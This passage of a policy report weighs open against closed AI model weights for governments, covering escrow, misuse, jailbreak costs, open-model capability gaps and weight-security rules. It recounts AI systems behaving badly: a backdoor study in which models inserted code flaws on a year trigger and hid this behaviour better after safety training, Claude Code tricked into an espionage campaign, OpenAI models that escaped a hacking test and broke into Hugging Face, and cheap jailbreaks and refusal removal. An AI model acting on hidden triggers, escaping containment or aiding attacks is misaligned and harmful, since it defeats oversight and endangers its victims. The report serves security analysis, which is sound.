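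The conditions for release are harder to settle. Bankruptcy is a fairly clear one. But if a developer withdraws its model because officials have used it for mass surveillance, the two sides will disagree about whether the customer broke the contract or the developer abandoned the customer. A developer that agrees to release the weights in that case gives up its strongest sanction. If the contract doesn't require release in that case, the government remains exposed to the kind of dispute that the Pentagon feared.

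Escrow also creates another copy of the weights that could be stolen. The escrow agent could keep this copy offline and encrypted, with the key split between several people, which would make it easier to protect than a copy in daily use. For a foreign government, the agent's location also matters, because the US government could forbid an American agent to release the weights.

Even a perfect escrow arrangement provides only the last version deposited, so the government would still have a model that is no longer updated. Escrow can cover the months it takes to move to another supplier, but it would have done little for the Pentagon, which already had static copies of Claude on its networks and was worried about future versions.

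### Open weights on government servers

With an open-weight model, a government can keep its own copy without asking anyone. Nobody can switch that copy off remotely, and the government can train away refusals that interfere with its work. Export controls may stop future releases, but they can't remove a copy the government already has.

Governments have started to use such models, in different ways:

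- In September 2025, the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced an arrangement to give them easier access to Meta's Llama models. The announcement does not show how many agencies run Llama for important work.
- In the same month, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model they had trained themselves, together with its training data and methods.
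- In November 2025, AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions had used American open models as their base.
- In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use the models of the French company Mistral on infrastructure under French control.

These choices address different kinds of dependence. Singapore can change its base model when a better one appears, but it relies on foreign companies to keep publishing models. Switzerland depends least on any company, since its institutions know how to train the next version. France mainly reduced its exposure to foreign governments, but the ministry may still depend on Mistral because Mistral keeps some of its models closed.

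### What open weights cost

The first drawback is lower capability, since the UK AI Security Institute estimates that leading Chinese open models are four to seven months behind. An agency might not notice the difference when translating or searching documents, but a few months may be too long when it needs to find software flaws before an enemy does. Open models could also be further behind the models that developers haven't released.

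A government that runs a model itself also has to pay for hardware and staff. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run. The agency also has to employ people to run the machines, fix the software, build safety systems and test each new release. A developer of closed models spreads these costs over many customers. A small ministry that runs one model for a few hundred officials can't, and may end up paying a contractor and depending on it instead.

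Officials also can't read what a model will do from its weights, because nobody can yet examine weights and rule out a hidden instruction. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and in some tests it taught the models to hide it better.

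A developer could plant harmful behaviour in an open model before publishing it, and this risk matters more because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. A digital signature or fingerprint can show that nobody changed a file after its developer published it, but not that the developer was honest. An agency can reduce the risk by running the model without an internet connection, limiting what it can do and having another model check the code it writes. The agency can also choose a model like Apertus, whose published training data lets outsiders look for planted material, though such models are weaker than the best.

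Open weights therefore protect a government well against a supplier that withdraws or restricts its model, but only partly against one that tampers with it. A ministry could use a closed model for work that needs the highest capability and keep an open one ready on its own servers. To test the fallback, it would have to switch off the closed model occasionally and see which work stops.

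## Do closed weights reduce misuse when capable open models exist?

The open models that give a ministry a fallback are also available to criminals, terrorists and hostile states. Someone whose request Claude refuses can download a Chinese model and try again, and no company will see the second request. Closed weights therefore reduce misuse only if the safeguards around hosted models stop most harmful requests, monitoring catches most of the people who get past those safeguards before they do much damage, and no open model is nearly as good at the harmful task.

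Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that closed weights mostly delay misuse, by roughly three to seven months. The value of that delay depends on how defenders use it.

### What it costs to get past the safeguards

A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of jailbreaking four hosted models. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, ran several hundred thousand prompts to test the models' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as techniques that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and calculated how much an attacker with its tools would have to spend to find one.

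The cost of finding a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find a jailbreak that worked in every field, and $24 was enough to find one for cyber attacks alone. Finding a jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would need more than $14,000 to find one.

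A $14,000 cost would deter a curious amateur, but not a serious attacker. It is slightly more than the budget RAND assigns to a single professional hacker, and under 2% of a criminal syndicate's. FAR.AI also assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and noted that for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by ten. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But defences are improving. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

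Removing an open model's refusals costs very little. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 to remove most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion weights. Only one person has to do this, because they can publish the altered copy for everyone else. Some recent models don't need altering. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on offensive hacking and sensitive biology. The closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish that part of the test.

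A developer of open models can make misuse harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open protein models, with little loss of other abilities, but that further training might restore what was removed. This still protects better than refusals, because a misuser has to obtain the missing data and train the model on it, rather than unlock abilities it already has.

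The best safeguards on hosted models therefore meaningfully hinder misuse by people with little skill or money. But someone who wants to misuse a model can choose among hosted models as well as open ones, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's stronger safeguards protect the public less if Grok can do the same job for $24.

### What monitoring catches, and when

Developers publish reports about misuse they have found on their services. In the best-known one, from November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and told the model that the work was legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in only for a handful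 of important decisions.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the campaign, closed accounts as it found them, warned victims and informed the authorities. By then, the group had already broken into a small number of its targets. In August 2025, Anthropic had reported a similar criminal case, in which someone used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Monitoring ended both campaigns but did not prevent them.

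A state can easily replace a banned account; the distillation campaigns used thousands of fraudulent ones. The logs may be more useful than the ban, because Anthropic could see from them which organisations the group was attacking, warn those organisations, and use what it learned to recognise the next campaign sooner. Nobody has such logs when an attacker runs an open model on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues accordingly consider misuse of open models harder to trace as well as harder to prevent.

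In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). An open-source agent can run on a hosted model, so this alone doesn't prove that the attackers used an open model. If they did, its developer couldn't have warned the government or closed the attackers' account.

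Threat reports don't show how much misuse developers missed, because they describe only the cases that monitoring caught. Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months that its biology filters were off for contract workers, which is a reason to doubt how much monitoring catches. Developers also choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't check most of the details.

Even a successful ban holds attackers back only until an open model catches up. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, was about as good at long simulated attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after it discovered the espionage campaign. So nine months after losing its accounts, the group could have run a model that was probably at least as good at hacking as the one it had lost, without anyone monitoring its use.

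### How far behind the open models are

The newest estimate of the gap between open and closed models is from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) compared models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. For each open model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

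The gap between the best open and closed models grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. It was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. Averages are therefore more informative than the figure for a single day. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average of four months for January to May 2026, based on Epoch AI's index. Mozilla calculated 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

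The evidence doesn't show that the gap in general ability between open and closed models is steadily closing. Epoch estimated the gap at about three months in October 2025 and slightly more in 2026. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta published it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

For misuse, the gap between open and closed models in dangerous abilities matters more than the gap in general ability, and researchers have measured it best for hacking. AISI's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months, less than in 2025, covers only hacking. The range comes from two kinds of test in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks,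 it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that the gap in October was at the upper end of AISI's range, even though they tested a newer open model, GLM-5.3. This may be because closed models had improved unusually fast in the meantime. AISI saw some of the largest jumps since it began testing when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April. It warned that its July estimate didn't predict whether open models would soon match them.

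The choice of test also matters, because an open model can match the frontier at finding flaws and still be behind at exploiting them. According to Axios, the Chinese company Z.ai reported that its open model GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn flaws into working attacks, it came third, behind those two.

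### What a weaker model can still do

A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran in July, just before Moonshot published the weights. One task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models.

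Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven out of ten. An attacker can make up for some of this difference by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, twelve attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt with the best closed model. Twelve attempts against the same well-defended company would probably set off an alarm, but a criminal who doesn't care which company pays the ransom can try a hundred companies once each.

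These figures overstate the danger in some ways. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately left open. The attack also started from inside the network. One success in ten attempts is too small a sample to estimate the true rate with much precision. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

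But the comparison with closed models understates how useful the open model is to a criminal. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, while a criminal using the public versions has to get past those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more practical test from October. Firefox's developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An attacker could therefore use an open model half a year behind the frontier to attack a major browser in the days or weeks before its users received the update.

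Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was the weakest of the four.

### What a few months are worth

Whether a developer should publish a model depends on its marginal risk, the harm that publication adds beyond the harm people could already do with other tools. NTIA based its July 2024 study of published weights on this idea, comparing open models with closed ones and with other existing technology. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

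The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights changes quickly as open models improve. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5.1 in September 2026, everyone would have had access to a model well ahead of any open one. Publishing them on 3 December would have added little, at least in general ability, because the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro had the same score as Fable 5.1. Publishing the weights of Fable 5.2, which scored 368, would still have added a lot on that date.

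A worked case shows why the length of the gap matters so much. Suppose a new model can find a kind of software flaw that no earlier model could find. Its developer keeps the weights closed but lets defenders use the model, and they need D months to fix all the flaws, working at a steady rate. An open model with the same ability appears after g months. Until then, only a share b of misusers can exploit the flaws, namely those who get past both the safeguards and the monitoring. After that, all of them can. If the harm each month is proportional to the number of unfixed flaws, keeping the weights closed prevents this share of the harm that immediate publication would have caused:

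(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − g ÷ D)²], for g up to D

As an invented example, suppose 30% of misusers get past the safeguards and monitoring stops half of them in time, so b is 15%.

| Months until an open model catches up | Harm prevented if the fixes take 12 months | Harm prevented if the fixes take 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% |
| 3 | 37% | 20% |
| 6 | 64% | 37% |
| 12 | 85% | 64% |

The same restriction with the same safeguards prevents between 7% and 85% of the harm. With a gap of one month, even perfect safeguards would prevent only 16% if the fixes took a year. The early months matter most because most of the flaws remain unfixed then.

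AISI similarly describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. If defenders don't use that time, closed weights only postpone the harm. Some defences also take much longer than a software update. A country may need many years to prepare for new biological weapons, so a delay of a few months would help little. Where defences take this long, it matters much more whether anyone ever publishes a capable model than whether a particular company keeps its own weights closed.

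Marginal risk is also a poor guide to the combined effect of many releases. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32%, so Moonshot could argue that it was adding only eight points to what was already available. The next developer could say the same about a model that scores 40%. A government that judges each model only against its predecessor would never see a strong reason to object, even though the releases together would give everyone a very capable hacking tool.

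### When safeguards stop the defenders

Safeguards against hacking can also block people trying to stop a hacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives an example from July. An autonomous AI system had used a malicious dataset to get into the company's systems, stolen credentials and moved through several groups of internal computers over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events, far too many for people to read quickly.

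Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models. This required sending them many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

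Hugging Face didn't know at the time which model had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026) reported that OpenAI identified its own models as the intruder five days after the disclosure. These were the models that had escaped from OpenAI's hacking test. The harm in this case therefore came from closed models inside their developer's laboratory, and the safeguards on the public versions of hosted models hindered the victim.

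The company's business is hosting open models, so it has an interest in showing that they are useful. But it said explicitly that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised organizations to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an incident. A national cyber security agency has even more reason to do this, because its logs may contain state secrets.

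Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that the systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more, according to The Next Web. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos called this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Papadatos thinks developers should not publish models with dangerous abilities.

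Whether open or closed weights help more depends partly on the defender. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and enough processors to run a large model at short notice, but most hospitals have neither. A hosted model that refuses attackers may be more useful to a hospital than an open model it can't run. But closed weights help less if the hosted model also refuses defenders' requests. In the worked case, if refusals increased the time needed for fixes from 12 months to 24, a three-month gap would prevent 20% of the harm instead of 37%.

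Developers can partly avoid this drawback by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This works for organisations that apply in advance, but a company that has just discovered an intruder can't wait to be vetted.

### Would closed weights be stolen anyway?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China. He wrote that China's spies were skilled, the weights would fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies were far from able to stop someone stealing them. He concluded that closed models would leave a few companies and America's adversaries with the best AI, while universities, small businesses and everyone else went without.

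Zuckerberg was largely right about security. More than two years after he made his argument, OpenAI and Anthropic still can't count on stopping a leading intelligence service from stealing their models. But a state that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, while publishing the weights also gives them to criminals. If the companies can keep criminals out, closed weights still reduce criminal misuse even when a foreign state already has a copy. Zuckerberg's argument is stronger against people who want closed weights mainly to keep AI from China.

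Meta has since changed course twice. In April 2026, it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). The model was close to the frontier. On Epoch's index, it was only three points behind GPT-5.5, which came out two weeks later. In August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of small models that run on a laptop, and said it planned to do the same with Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, according to Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*. Nolan suggests that Meta may partly have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

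Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay that accompanied the August release, puts more weight on power than on theft. He calls a balance of power the "foundation of safety" and considers it dangerous to rely on a few institutions to control superintelligence and use it well. Better security wouldn't answer this argument, because it doesn't depend on how well companies guard their weights. But the argument assumes that people with equally good models can hold each other in check. That is plausible for fraud or hacking, where a bank can use a model to find its own weaknesses, but less so for a biological attack, because a good model can't protect someone from an infection the way it can repair a program.

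### Export controls on published weights

Export controls can't recall weights that are already public. They can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints", according to the introduction to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), a legal analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

American rules have so far been strictest for models that developers can still control. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of certain closed models but exempted published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it treated access to a hosted model as an export, and Anthropic could comply because it ran the service. The White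 House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web.

Exempting published weights from the rules makes some sense, since nobody can stop them from spreading. But the exemption also lets a developer escape the rules by publishing its model, which it can't undo. A control on open models would have to apply before publication.

Just Security, a law and security publication, has published an argument against controls on open model weights. Under such controls, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, which would end open access. The controls would probably hold back American innovation without reducing foreign risks much, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. They also could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model, and the best open models are Chinese.

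Washington has therefore considered pressuring companies that make or offer Chinese models. A September 2026 essay in Lawfare mentions efforts to make companies liable for hosting these models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions were "on the table". By then, more than 230 other companies and organisations had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in warning against broad restrictions. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it.

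Making hosts liable would reduce misuse somewhat, because a large open model needs a dozen or more expensive processors and many small-time criminals would rather rent access than run it themselves. A host that feared prosecution would check its customers and watch for abuse, much as the developer of a closed model does. But better-equipped criminals and foreign states would run the model on their own machines or on machines rented abroad. Liability might most hurt lawful users like Hugging Face.

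Controls on advanced chips act earlier, by making the next open model slower and more expensive to train. They could lengthen the gap, and in the worked case a six-month gap prevents much more harm than a three-month gap. They can't remove models that are already public.

Developers can lengthen the lag between closed and open models by delaying the release of their own weights. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes publishing models in tiers, with each model becoming open only when there is credible evidence that its developer or others can manage the risks. The think tank wants public AI safety institutes to set the thresholds, because one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

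Z.ai took a small step toward more cautious releases in August 2026. It had published GLM-5.2 without any safety framework, but at first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. By mid-October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking, so the partners' head start can't have been much longer than two months.

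## What do governments require of their suppliers?

Governments check how well AI suppliers protect official data, but mostly let the suppliers decide how well to protect their own weights. In December 2025, the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security rules that cover weights. Congress set no deadline, and the programme it wanted to use to check compliance is now partly on hold.

### Rules for data and rules for weights

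FedRAMP and the Pentagon's impact levels set stricter requirements for more sensitive official data. Suppose a developer supplies the same model to a parks service and an intelligence agency. The parks service handles little sensitive data, so its cloud service needs only a basic authorisation. But a thief who copies the weights from that service gets the model the intelligence agency uses. The developer may also run the model for the general public on servers that no government has authorised.

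Rules for weights therefore have to depend on what the model can do and cover every copy, including those that no official uses. Few current rules or proposals do both.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Attackers covered | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP and impact levels | In force | Anyone after official data | Outside assessors and officials | The service loses its authorisation |
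| Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act | Law, with no deadline for the detailed rules | Insiders and the most capable hackers | Not settled | Lost contracts, and fraud claims over false assurances |
| Executive Order 14409 | Framework complete but unpublished | Anyone who might steal a model during the government's early access | The NSA decides which models qualify | No formal penalty |
| Senate bills on reporting | Pending | Insiders, foreign spies and the model itself | The Pentagon, from the companies' own reports | Breach of contract, under one of the bills |
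| EU code of practice | In force for companies that signed | At least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |

### The defence act

Congress sets US defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, comes closest to a security standard for model weights. It requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and write the requirements into its purchasing rules. The requirements will bind companies that develop, store or host the systems, and the section explicitly covers model weights.

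The most capable systems need the strictest protection, similar to what the government gives its own national security systems. That is probably well above Security Level 3 (SL3), which is roughly where OpenAI and Anthropic are now.

The section covers "all associated components" in a system's development and deployment, which seems to include the developer's own copy of the weights. But the requirements have to be "narrowly tailored" to what each company does, so the Pentagon could limit them to the servers it uses and leave easier targets unprotected. The Pentagon also has to weigh each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. Developers could use that clause to oppose most of the measures at SL4, because nearly all of them slow research.

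Congress wanted the framework to build on existing programmes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses defence contractors that handle certain sensitive data. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 defence act and took until autumn 2025 to finalise; at that pace, the rules for AI would be ready in 2031.

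The Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to start, and began a review to reduce the burden on companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. That phase would have required many contractors that had assessed themselves to get certification from outside assessors. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that a separate section of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to complete a framework for assessing AI models, including security requirements, by June 2027.

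A supplier that ignores the security clauses in its contract risks financial penalties as well as the loss of business. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* predicts that AI companies will repeat the experience of other defence contractors, some of which paid settlements to the Justice Department after accepting security clauses they did not meet. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times what a false assurance cost it.

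*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA and partner agencies published in April 2024, recommends keeping model weights in an isolated, tightly restricted part of the network and using protective hardware where possible. But it addresses organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else, so it suits a ministry with its own copy of a model better than a frontier developer. FedScoop reported that the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill, would have the NSA write a playbook that includes measures to protect weights and counter insider threats. The playbook would give developers more guidance on stopping spies, but would not by itself require them to follow it.

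### The June order and its secret framework

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with the government.

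The order does not set a security standard for the developers' own systems. The framework's security conditions apply to the government's early access, which must have "appropriate" protection against hackers and insiders. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says these safeguards matter because early access gives the government a copy of an unreleased model. But the order mentions only "access", which the developer could also provide through an API while keeping the weights. That would be much safer, especially if hackers have been inside several federal agencies, as US officials suspect.

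The framework leaves out some models that a thief would want. The classified tests measure hacking, so a model that was exceptionally good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days also count back from a planned release, which a model for internal use may never have. In an August letter, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, suggested that unreleased models might escape existing oversight and urged the administration to strengthen their security (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Open-weight models are also exempt, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

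The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement, but companies may have little real choice. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls against Anthropic's two best models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the framework a "soft compliance" system and said companies had no room to refuse once the White House considered a model a security risk (Gao, 2026, *White House convenes AI giants behind closed doors*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). A legal commentary on Mondaq likewise predicts that participation will be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk reputational harm and more government scrutiny.

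The government finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details. Officials showed the framework to the large companies that attended a White House meeting. Smaller developers that want to supply the government therefore have to prepare without having read the rules, unlike their biggest competitors.

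### Bills before Congress

Two Senate bills would require military suppliers to report thefts. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the first, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would add a clause to new and existing contracts requiring developers to report, within 72 hours, any theft of weights, attempted theft, or attempt by a model to copy its own weights out. The Pentagon would pass each report to the NSA's AI Security Center, among others, and notify Congress within seven days.

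*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a second bill, which Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October. It covers companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their weights, how they protect their models and any incidents they suspect, and certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate. They would also have to report a theft within 72 hours.

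Under these bills, the government would learn about thefts that might otherwise stay secret. It could then warn other developers and assume that an enemy has the model. But the 72 hours start when the company discovers the theft, so a company that monitors its network badly would have less to report. The regular certifications would help more, because a company would have to find out who can access its weights before signing, and a false signature might expose it to a fraud claim.

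Supporters have tried to put similar provisions into the defence act for 2027. Banks said the act would require contractors to report possible insider threats, and mentioned Chinese nationals at American laboratories, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. A rule based on nationality would miss an American whom a recruiter has bribed or deceived, and the companies could lose good researchers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is a much weaker proposal. It would have the Pentagon advise contractors on vetting and monitoring staff, but states that they need not follow the advice. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the act, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*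 (2026).

Other bills would also cover developers that don't supply the military. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for testing frontier models before public release. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the act after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Containment would also help protect weights, since a model that can leave its test environment might reach the servers that store them.

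### Rules that apply without a contract

The European Union regulates developers whether or not they sell to governments. Its AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models offered in Europe and for the hardware they run on. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more detailed. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the act.

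In the code's safety and security chapter, developers commit to naming the attackers that their defences should withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. A developer could therefore reasonably leave out a state's top-priority operations for a modest model, but would find that harder to justify for a model that armies want.

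The commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, so a developer may no longer have to guard an old model once a better open one comes out. This exemption makes sense for preventing misuse, but a government that had fine-tuned the old model on secret material would still need to protect its own version.

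The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act does not cover AI systems used only for military or national security purposes, but a developer that sells the same model to European businesses still has to protect it.

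California requires less. Under a 2025 law, the largest developers have to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. They have to report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied a model, the theft would probably not become reportable for years, if ever.

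### Four ways to enforce security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND study, examined seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health care, to see what might work for AI. It found that the successful ones had capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied. The Pentagon's rules for model weights still lack detailed requirements and a working system to verify compliance.

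The researchers described three regimes for AI developers, plus a fourth approach without binding rules:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standard | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

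A government-enforced standard would require Congress to pass a law covering every developer of high-risk models. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect sites, review quarterly risk reports and try to break into the companies' systems. It could fine a company or suspend its operations. Mitch and colleagues think this approach has the best chance of stopping state attackers, because companies couldn't avoid the rules by giving up government business.

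Authorisation for federal use would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. Outside assessors would check each company, and the government could suspend or withdraw a company's authorisation. The government could set this up without a new law. Because the requirements would vary with the sensitivity of the data and the impact of a breach, they could repeat FedRAMP's main weakness in protecting weights, which is that a developer would have to do little to protect a very capable model if agencies used it only for routine work.

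An industry consortium could instead certify its members after an outside audit, list them publicly and remove those that fail. The companies know which measures are practical, and might be more willing to follow rules they had helped write. But a consortium that needs members has a reason to keep its standards low. According to Gao, Google has proposed a similar arrangement for safety audits, run by an independent body with industry support and federal oversight. The oversight would help only if officials could reject a weak standard.

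Under the fourth approach, companies would choose their own security measures while the government helped them with standards, intelligence, break-in tests and staff vetting. This approach would burden companies least, but protection would remain uneven. A thief needs only one good model, so if several companies have models of similar quality, the thief can target the least secure company.

Mitch and colleagues do not recommend a single approach, because the choice depends on how dangerous AI could become. The companies' own warnings support the strict approach. If a stolen model helped cause a catastrophe, most victims would have no contract with the developer and no say in its security budget.

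### How far buying power reaches

Banks and Gillibrand want to use the Pentagon's purchasing power to improve security before Congress regulates the whole industry. Contract conditions are quicker to introduce than a general law, and companies agree to them voluntarily. They could also protect other customers, because a developer has to secure its commercial data centres too if a condition covers every copy of the weights. Crowell & Moring expect the Pentagon's rules to influence security standards well beyond the defence market, because the department buys so much.

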